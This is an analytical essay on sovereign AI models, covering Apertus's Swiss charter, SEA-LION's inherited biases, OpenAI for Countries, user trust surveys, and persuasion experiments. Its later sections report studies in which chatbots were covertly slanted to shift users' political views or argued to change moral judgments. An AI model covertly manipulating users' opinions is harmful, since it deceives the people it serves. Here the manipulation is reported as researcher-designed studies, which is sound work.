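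None of these aims requires a model to hold particular values. A data centre in Frankfurt protects European data equally well however its model answers questions about marriage. Language is a more cultural motive, but it too mainly requires local competence. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder told Gordon that schools, hospitals and the police there use Cantonese, so AI that can't handle it is essentially useless.

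One of South Korea's motives concerned values, or at least official positions. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this answer conflicted with the South Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. Better knowledge of Korea would not have fixed the problem, because GPT-4 already had information about the islets and its critics wanted a different answer.

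### Can a model "codify" a culture?

Companies that sell sovereign AI often present culture as one of its main benefits. In 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia sells processors for such projects, so it profits from them whether or not they codify a country's culture.

Yew and colleagues reply that these companies are turning sovereignty into a product and defining it to suit their business. They compare Nvidia with 20th-century oil companies. Aramco, then American-owned, presented itself as a partner in building the Saudi nation. But countries with oil mostly learned to operate foreign companies' machinery, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Similarly, a country that builds its model with Nvidia's software may need a licence to deploy it, which starts at $4,500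 a year for each processor. The promise to preserve cultures can also distract from how companies treat the people who supply the data. Scale AI, which sells labelled data to model developers, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language.

This is a good argument about dependence, but it doesn't show whether a model can capture a culture. A country could buy all its chips from Nvidia and still have a model that reflects its customs well.

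*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the more modest claim that national models answer questions about their own country better than other models do. Ten models answered questions in six languages, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o scored 88% on the Korean questions, compared with 72% for HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 73%, 27 points more than the Thai model Typhoon. But Alibaba's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, 85% to 82%.

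Size probably explains part of these gaps, since Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters. National models have grown since 2024. One Korean model in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety and culture benchmark for ten countries, has 236 billion parameters. Still, the results show that a foreign developer can build a model with good local knowledge.

### Switzerland's written values

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Slides from CSCS (2026) list alignment with Swiss values among the project's aims.

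*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, which the project's researchers based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Much of the charter would suit any country, including its requirements to answer accurately, be courteous and refuse harmful requests. Under the more recognisably Swiss clauses, the AI should avoid taking sides too soon, prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, favour local and decentralised solutions, and encourage gradual rather than abrupt change.

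This places Apertus between pluralist neutrality and endorsement of a polity's values. If a user asked about a dispute over immigration, an assistant that followed the charter would give several views and avoid favoring any culture. But if a user asked how to reform a country's schools, it would lean towards gradual, local changes. Someone who believed in strong central government could reasonably call that taking a side.

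The researchers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. For the average article, 97% of those who expressed a view thought chatbots should follow it. This shows that the charter is acceptable to the Swiss public, but not that it is distinctively Swiss, because the survey had no foreign comparison group and few people anywhere would object to accurate answers. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as most important. They ranked the article on collective decisions, which contains the clauses on consensus and decentralisation, among the less important.

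The researchers also recommend a system prompt that tells Apertus to emphasise consensus and federalism, and to write German the Swiss way, without the letter ß. Anyone who runs the model can delete these instructions, leaving only the values it learned in training.

The charter no longer has a national name. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), which announced version 1.5 of the model in July, calls it the Apertus Charter. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* advertises "open values" alongside open data. Published values may be a better selling point than Swiss ones for a model that people download around the world. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* counts over four million downloads in the first year.

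### Singapore, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia

Singapore's SEA-LION is much more typical. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops it for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models on up to 150 billion tokens of questions and answers, reasoning, computer code and translations. The larger model's score on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for the region's languages, rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

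These are gains in local competence. A single set of regional values would be hard to define, because the model serves Muslim-majority Indonesia, Communist Vietnam and monarchical Thailand. In its description of an earlier version from May 2026, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it.

Training on local text can still produce a political slant that nobody chose. Context's *Singapore government-backed project builds large language model trained on Southeast Asian data* describes how an early version of SEA-LION answered a question about Suharto, Indonesia's authoritarian former president. Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION mostly stressed his achievements. A researcher quoted in the article warns that a model trained on text from countries with strict media censorship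 can learn incomplete or misleading accounts.

In South Korea, where the Dokdo dispute raised the question of official positions, the main public programme focuses on access. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that the science ministry has chosen three consortia, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to offer every citizen free and unlimited AI. The services must run mainly on domestic models and are due to launch fully by the end of 2026. The domestic-model requirement does not determine how the models answer questions about Dokdo. The government also plans to subsidise the running costs from 2027, which would give it some leverage over the answers.

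Chae and colleagues write that India's BharatGen emphasises training on Indian datasets to represent the country's many languages. Saudi Arabia relies more on foreign help. Gordon reports that Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, introduced in September 2026 an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

Judged by what their makers say they want, most of these projects stop at local competence.

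| Project | Starting point and training data | Main stated aim | Who sets the aim | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch, on open text in 1,811 languages | Open, multilingual AI that follows a published charter | University researchers, who then surveyed residents | Between pluralist neutrality and endorsement |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Foreign models, with further training in Southeast Asian languages | Skill with the region's languages and cultures | AI Singapore, with state funding | Local competence |
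| AI for All (South Korea) | Mainly Korean companies' models | Free access for every citizen | The science ministry | Local competence |
| BharatGen (India) | Indian datasets | Representing India's many languages | A national initiative | Local competence |
| Humain's Arabic model (Saudi Arabia) | A model built by MiniMax | Strong performance in Arabic | A state-backed company | Local competence |

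### What a national model inherits from a foreign one

Building on an existing model saves a country most of the cost of training, but the new model inherits some of the original's weaknesses and views. SEA-LION-v4.8, for example, inherited a purely technical weakness by keeping Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did, so less text in these languages fits into a conversation. The developers concede that more training data cannot fully make up for this.

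Political positions can also carry over from a base model. AI Singapore has built SEA-LION on several foreign base models. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported the move to Qwen in November 2025. Another version from late 2025 used Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

The May 2026 version of SEA-LION was built using two of Alibaba's Qwen models. AI Singapore started with one and trained it to match the predictions of a larger one, Qwen3.5, a method called distillation. Although the training examples were Southeast Asian, SEA-LION learned to match Qwen's predictions on them. A smaller Qwen3.5 model used official framing most often in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

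Some evidence suggests that distillation passes on such behaviour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites earlier research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government, so a carefully neutral answer could fail. Qwen 2.5 passed three questions in Chinese and two in English, and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

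Changing the base model does not necessarily solve the problem. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found that a modified Qwen still affirmed Beijing's position on Taiwan, and that an unmodified Nvidia model leaned the same way when questioned in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Chinese models also differ from one another. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, an informal forum test, found far less pro-Chinese bias in Qwen3-32B than in MiniMax-M2.7. This is weak evidence, because the model that judged the answers was closely related to one of the models tested, but a government choosing between Chinese base models would have reason to compare them.

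Ko did not test SEA-LION, whose later training may have changed what it inherited. A good test would be to give the Qwen and Gemma versions a Vietnamese user's question about the South China Sea, where Vietnam and China have rival claims. If only the Qwen version used Beijing's terms, AI Singapore would have changed the model's position on a regional dispute just by changing suppliers. Gao and colleagues showed with Qwen that further training can replace an inherited position, but the developer has to know about the position and train against it.

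Haslett and colleagues found an American moral outlook in Chinese models, which suggests that even a model trained from scratch is not free of foreign influence. The influence on Apertus is more direct. To train it on controversial subjects, Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the full text of the charter and had it rate candidate answers from 1 to 9. A Chinese model's ratings therefore determined which answers were treated as the best fit with Swiss values. The researchers checked the ratings by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse and seeing whether its scores fell. This check can show that the model rates bad answers lower, but it would not reveal a political preference between two good ones.

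### ChatGPT for one country

A government can also ask a foreign company to adapt its assistant. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 and says it wants ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that one big open question was how far the company would customise ChatGPT.

Under its February 2026 localization policy, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used anywhere, including in government projects, for purposes such as persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding people's participation in civic life. It also promises to present facts in a balanced way and disclose what it has omitted or added, but it makes these promises for consumer products that it runs itself, such as ChatGPT.

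The difference matters because a ministry might build its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. The first set of limits would cover that chatbot, but the promises about consumer products might not, so a citizen using it might have no guarantee of learning that an answer was incomplete.

The policy also protects facts from local changes better than it protects advice. A local default of telling users to put their parents' wishes first might be allowed, because it need not change any fact. OpenAI's first pilot avoids most of these difficulties. It adapts ChatGPT for students in Estonia by using local curricula and teaching methods, which is a matter of local competence.

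The version planned for the United Arab Emirates is a harder case. eWeek, citing the news site Semafor, reports that a person involved said one goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This is a second-hand account from an unnamed source, but if it is accurate, the assistant would promote the government's line. OpenAI's rules would let it speak respectfully of the ruling families, but if it left out the imprisonment of a critic, it would have to tell the user what kind of information was missing. OpenAI also plans to keep offering the standard ChatGPT in the Emirates, changed only where the law requires, so users there could compare the two.

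Suppliers have their own political aims. OpenAI's document on the programme's security lists an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles. A government that buys a local ChatGPT therefore also accepts limits set by an American company. If it finds them too strict, it can download an open Chinese model and retrain it, and would then largely choose that assistant's limits itself.

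## Do users trust and prefer an assistant that shares their nation or opinions?

Users rate an assistant higher when it shares their opinions, and users in China trust DeepSeek a little more than ChatGPT. Neither result shows that people want an assistant with a national identity in the strict sense, because researchers have mostly tested other things. Their studies vary four factors that are easy to confuse.

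1. National label: she learns that a Brazilian company made the assistant, but its answers are the same as a foreign assistant's.
2. Agreement with the user: the assistant takes her side on whatever she raises, even if most Brazilians disagree with her.
3. Cultural fit: the assistant's manner, examples and assumptions are familiar to Brazilians.
4. Open endorsement of a polity: the assistant presents the values of Brazil's constitution as its own and argues from them.

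An assistant has a national identity in the strict sense only if it openly endorses a nation, and that endorsement can conflict with a user's opinions. For example, an assistant that endorsed Brazil's republican constitution would argue against a Brazilian user who wanted to restore the monarchy.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025. All had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product, and many were students. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales for two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that an assistant is competent and reliable. Affective trust is more emotional and includes being willing to share feelings and ideas with the assistant.

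The survey also measured trust in institutions, such as whether respondents thought the officials who govern AI are trustworthy. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Group and kind of trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, cognitive | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Everyone, affective | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Low institutional trust, cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 |
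| Low institutional trust, affective | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High institutional trust, cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| High institutional trust, affective | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Overall, people trusted DeepSeek more than ChatGPT, by 0.13 standard deviations for cognitive trust, which is very small, and 0.38 for affective trust. People with little trust in institutions trusted the two assistants about equally, although Huang and colleagues had thought they might favour ChatGPT for its independence. People with high institutional trust also trusted ChatGPT more than other people did, so part of the pattern may be that some people are more trusting in general, or more likely to agree with questionnaire statements.

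A survey like this can't show how much of the advantage comes from nationality, because the two assistants differ in many other ways. DeepSeek may write better Chinese. It is also much easier to reach, since people in mainland China need a virtual private network (VPN) or an unofficial copy to use ChatGPT. One of the statements used to measure cognitive trust was that the assistant runs reliably with few technical problems, and someone whose VPN keeps dropping would probably disagree with that about ChatGPT regardless of its nationality.

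Habit is another possible explanation. The questionnaire asked how often people used each assistant, but Huang and colleagues do not list frequency of use among the factors they controlled for. They also asked whether users would be upset if the service were suspended, and anyone who relied on an assistant every day would be. The published questionnaire places several statements about the Party and the government before the ratings of DeepSeek, which may also have made respondents think of national loyalty.

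The link with institutional trust is better evidence that nationality matters, because dropped connections annoy people regardless of their view of the government. But familiarity could also explain the link, since people who distrust the authorities may use ChatGPT more and be more used to it.

Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese tools. A teacher said that choosing Doubao, a Chinese assistant, felt like "supporting our own team". An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she would know where to complain if it leaked. A graduate student also kept her data with DeepSeek, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on the government's shortcomings, because Chinese assistants gave only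 template answers.

A single trust score would combine the teacher's pride, the office worker's legal concerns and the student's fear of surveillance. Only the pride has much to do with identity. The student would also be hard to score on any scale, because she trusts each assistant for a different purpose.

### The effect of the label alone

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced 403 American adults to a chatbot called either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, so only the label differed. Before the conversation, people who had read the Chinese description trusted the chatbot's intentions and integrity less, but trusted its ability to do its job just as much. The label made no clear difference to how much the chatbot changed people's minds.

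The Chinese survey also found a larger gap in emotional trust than in perceived competence. Together, the two studies suggest that nationality mainly affects whether people think an assistant is on their side. But both studies involve rival powers. Huang and colleagues cite parallel surveys in which Chinese and American respondents each trusted their own government most, and the rival's least, on global AI governance. A Brazilian might care much less whether an assistant came from France or Canada.

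Some people prefer domestic AI because they believe it handles domestic subjects better. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026) found in four studies that consumers were more likely to use a domestic AI's content when it was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign one. The gap shrank when a foreign AI had tried to localise, so a foreign company might win over many of these people without endorsing their country's views. Their belief can also be wrong, since GPT-4o beat the Korean and Thai models on local questions in the tests by Chae and colleagues.

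### Shared opinions and shared personality

Agreement with the user has a clearer effect. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5 for about three to five minutes. Topics included higher taxes on the rich, animal testing and quotas for women in leadership. After measuring each participant's opinion and extroversion, the researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against a position and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

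| Rating of the assistant | Effect of shared opinion | Effect of shared personality |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

An increase of one standard deviation in agreement went with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in trust. Participants also found an assistant warmer when it shared their opinions (a correlation of 0.26). The effects are reliable but modest, and agreement accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

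Sharing a personality with the assistant did not help, and the slightly negative effects came from introverts. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with an equally reserved partner.

A national assistant gains only a limited advantage from sharing its users' opinions, because people in the same country disagree with each other. Suppose that agreeing with a user raises their trust by one unit and disagreeing lowers it by one unit. If a country were split 60–40 and the assistant took the majority's side, trust would rise among 60% of users and fall among 40%, so average trust would rise by only 0.2 units. In an evenly divided country, average trust would not rise at all.

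A balanced assistant might avoid the loss. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced users' views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users were more likely to trust neutrally worded answers.

### Do people in different countries want different assistants?

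For everyday requests, people's preferences seem to differ more within countries than between them, which weakens the case for a national assistant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 requests from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. Three expressed different values and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama.

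Most sets of answers contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Participants varied widely on both contrasts within every country, but the pattern was much the same in all five. This is surprising because the contrasts come from the World Values Survey, where they explain a lot of the variation between countries. Zhang and colleagues think this is because their requests were everyday and non-political. A typical request was for a headline about a holiday in Miami, whereas the survey covers subjects like abortion and God.

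However, the main analysis may understate national differences because it leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The American model's default answers thus suited Americans best and Indians least, although style or translation, and not only values, could explain this.

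Many Americans were poorly served too. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but only 41% of people's preferences did. A religious American and a religious Indian may both want an answer that the usual assistants don't give by default. Letting users choose would help both of them, while a national default would help only those who agreed with it.

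Few people mention national loyalty when they describe their ideal assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and 18% objected to assistants that were biased or tried to influence users. Two people asked for loyalty, and none asked for a sense of belonging.

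None of the participants asked for democracy either, though many presumably value it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people wrote whatever came to mind first and may not have mentioned things they took for granted. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and few were from the Global South. People who prefer to use AI in another language, and who might care more about having a national assistant, were therefore the least likely to take part.

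The 18% meant different things by bias. Some complained of a Western or "white male eurocentric" viewpoint, and others of a "woke/liberal" one. Among people who asked for truth, some wanted expert consensus and others wanted unpopular views. A few responses differed by region. For example, people from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers could not explain most of the differences.

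An assistant's manner can also affect how well it fits a culture. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second, they varied how humanlike a chatbot was by changing features such as its name, emojis, tone and warmth. They measured trust partly with a game played for money. The more humanlike design raised trust or engagement in some countries and could lower them in others.

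This is a good reason to adapt an assistant's manner to a country, but the experiment didn't change the assistant's values. A company could make its assistant more formal in one country and chattier in another, and still have it give the same balanced account of a disputed election in both.

### Assistants that show their loyalties

The closest evidence on openly partisan assistants comes from American party politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans access to two fact-checking chatbots. One used left-leaning sources such as the *Guardian*, and the other right-leaning sources such as Fox News. Participants saw example sources in advance, and coloured badges marked each source's leaning, but nobody told them outright that the chatbots were liberal or conservative.

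Fact-checks changed how much people trusted a headline even when a chatbot from the opposing side provided them. People may still prefer a chatbot from their own side. Preliminary research suggests that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok for fact-checks over the more neutral Perplexity. xAI has configured Grok to give conservative answers.

Sharing an identity with users does not make an assistant's disagreement welcome. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot about a political issue they had chosen. The study separately varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party and whether it agreed with the participant. Participants felt slightly less warmly towards their own party after a chatbot presented as a fellow member disagreed with them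 than after it agreed, though this difference had faded by a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

Participants were less satisfied when the chatbot acted as a fellow party member who disagreed with them or as a member of the opposing party who agreed. By objective measures, however, the quality of discussion in these conversations was as good or better.

This result matters for the national case because an assistant with a national identity would often have to disagree with its compatriots. But nationality may work differently from party membership. Democrats expect other Democrats to share most of their political positions, while few Brazilians expect that of all other Brazilians, so they might feel less betrayed when a "Brazilian" assistant disagrees with them.

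The same design could directly test how users respond to an assistant that openly endorses a polity. Japanese users, for instance, could talk to an assistant that argued from the values of either Japan's constitution or Germany's, and that either agreed or disagreed with the user. Researchers could then see whether users trusted a disagreeing assistant more when it argued from the values of their own constitution, and whether they made better decisions.

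### Why liking an assistant is weak evidence that it helps

Eder and colleagues used the same model throughout and assigned its position at random, so assistants that agreed with participants were no more capable than those that disagreed. Participants still rated the agreeing assistants as more competent and more persuasive, although the disagreeing ones changed participants' opinions more.

Users may also prefer an inaccurate answer without knowing it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 conversations from the same dataset in which half the participants had asked for truthfulness. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes, and another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is small, but it shows that someone can sincerely want the truth and still prefer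 an inaccurate answer.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues on conversations that could lead users to act against their own values or believe false things. Users rated these conversations higher than ones with an ordinary helpful assistant.

Ratings are still useful because users are the best judges of whether a tone is too familiar or an explanation too long, and an assistant can't help people who dislike it and stop using it. But users can't mark an answer down for leaving out something they have never heard of. If a student asks a Chinese model about a detention facility and it describes a vocational training centre, as one did in tests by Yang and colleagues, she may find the answer clear, polite and trustworthy. A better test would show her what the answer omitted and then ask whether she would use the assistant again.

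## Do assistants with built-in values change what their users think?

Assistants can change people's opinions when they argue for a position, even if people distrust them. There is much less evidence that an assistant changes political opinions just by leaning one way in ordinary use. Most experiments consist of a single conversation, and even a large field experiment in 2026 lasted only about three months, so the effects of using a national assistant for many years still have to be inferred.

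### Leaning and arguing

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of a model's ordinary lean with the effect of open argument. In the study, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. In most cases, they discussed a proposal for three minutes with a model that leaned left or right on that topic, then said whether they supported or opposed it. The researchers told the model only to stay on topic and behave naturally in some conversations, and to argue for one side in others.

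When the models behaved naturally, they did not detectably move people towards their own side (the estimate was −0.2 percentage points). The margin of error was small enough to rule out any effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Telling the models to argue increased the effect by 10.6 points.

This doesn't prove that a model's lean is harmless, because the models may have shown little of it. The researchers measured the lean with survey questions, and a model's survey answers may differ from what it tells users. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked five models real users' political questions, a panel of other models classified 64% to 80% of the answers as neutral.

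An assistant with a strict national identity is closer to the models that argued a side, so we should expect it to change more minds than today's assistants do through their accidental leanings. An assistant with local defaults is closer to the models that only leaned toward a side.

Assistants with built-in values might mainly influence people who are undecided. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that argued from a political stance shifted attitudes among its 336 participants. In an exploratory analysis of the conversations, open-minded moderates seemed the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. If so, a government could win over undecided citizens with such an assistant but harden its committed opponents.

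### Does it help to know where an assistant comes from?

An assistant seems to be nearly as persuasive when it is labeled as foreign. In the experiment that presented GPT-4o as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", Liu and colleagues had each participant debate either a political claim (that some government surveillance is necessary for national security) or a non-political one (that social media makes people stupid). The chatbot argued against the participant's view for three rounds.

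Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The data were about 12 times as likely if the chatbot's label had no effect on this change as if it had one. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less, but this hardly showed in the debates, where only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

Part of the 10-point rise might have happened without any debate, because people who start away from the middle of a scale often move towards it when asked again. The study had no group that skipped the debate, so it could not measure this shift separately. This problem affects both labels equally, so it does not undermine the comparison between them.

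A more important limitation is that the experiment varied the chatbot's stated nationality, not the values it argued for, and neither topic set Chinese interests against American ones. If "ZhengheAI" had argued that Taiwan belongs to China, more participants might have wondered who stood to benefit. The experiment therefore shows that disclosing an assistant's nationality may have little effect by itself, but it doesn't show that Americans are easily persuaded of Chinese values.

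A warning about political bias has a clearer effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens.

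| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| A general warning that AI can be biased | About the same as with no information |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favour the opposing party | 0.93 |
| The same warning, with facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the milder partisan one by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% with no warning to 22.1% with the strongest. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

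This suggests that if an assistant openly declares its values, people who see those values as hostile would resist its arguments more, though it would still persuade many of them. A vague disclaimer that "AI can be biased" would probably change little. Resistance can also keep people from correcting their mistakes, since the participants who resisted ChatGPT were keeping beliefs that most economists consider false. A declared national identity could similarly make foreigners less willing to accept accurate corrections.

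However, the warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested came from the researchers rather than the assistant, and users might give an assistant some credit for being honest about its values. The researchers also didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the study cannot show whether an assistant is more persuasive to its compatriots when it says it agrees with them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese label had no such effect because Americans feel less immediate hostility towards China than towards the opposing party. The messages also differed in content, since the partisan warning included which way the answers might lean, while the national label included only where a company was based. An assistant's stated values may therefore be more useful to a wary user than its country of origin.

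### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

People seldom ask an assistant to debate them, so *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when someone quietly slants a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. The researchers built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

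For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those other groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
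|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

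The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The shift on the three-question scale was barely statistically significant.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity is not the full explanation, however. The people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings changed their opinions no more than those with the fewest, although they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations.

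The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for covert argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at about 0.10 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the effect of open argument.

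Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to how people might use a national assistant. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer can therefore have a lasting effect when the user has asked about the subject, as a student does with a history question.

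### Why eight weeks can't tell us about decades

The field experiment's result could imply very different changes over a decade, depending on whether the effects add up or fade. Suppose covert argument moves opinion by 1 point every eight weeks. A decade has 65 eight-week periods, so opinion would move by 65 points if none of the effect faded. If each effect faded before the next began, the total would stay at 1 point. Neither extreme is likely. The weekly surveys showed no sign of growth, but an effect this small could grow slowly for years before a survey of this size detected it.

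Velez and colleagues also slanted the chatbot on only one policy issue, and their participants were adults who had grown up without it. A national assistant could apply the same values to history homework, family quarrels and the news, which would give it far more chances to influence what users think. It would also reach children before they had settled opinions.

The experiment also changed only the participants' chatbots, so someone whose chatbot criticised basic income still heard from friends, teachers and journalists whose chatbots did not. If the whole country used one model, these people might repeat its arguments instead of contradicting them. To detect this, researchers would have to assign different assistants to whole schools or towns and follow the people there for years.

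Competition is another safeguard that a national assistant might lack. Users of the slanted chatbot rated it more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it any less during the study. A company has to worry about losing such users, but a government that blocks foreign assistants does not, because dissatisfied users have fewer alternatives.

But there are also reasons to expect smaller effects. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid people to use the chatbot often. Opinions about religion or a disputed territory are probably harder to change. Many citizens also already hold the values that their national assistant would defend, so its main effect might be to keep their opinions from changing. An experiment that measures changes in opinion would miss this effect.

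### Moral judgments and priorities

A policy opinion is narrower than a value, and two studies suggest that conversations can also affect moral judgments and priorities. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgment and four with one that avoided moral argument.

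The persuasive chatbot always argued for the half of the scale opposite the participant's initial rating. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other cases did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out another explanation, which is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion.

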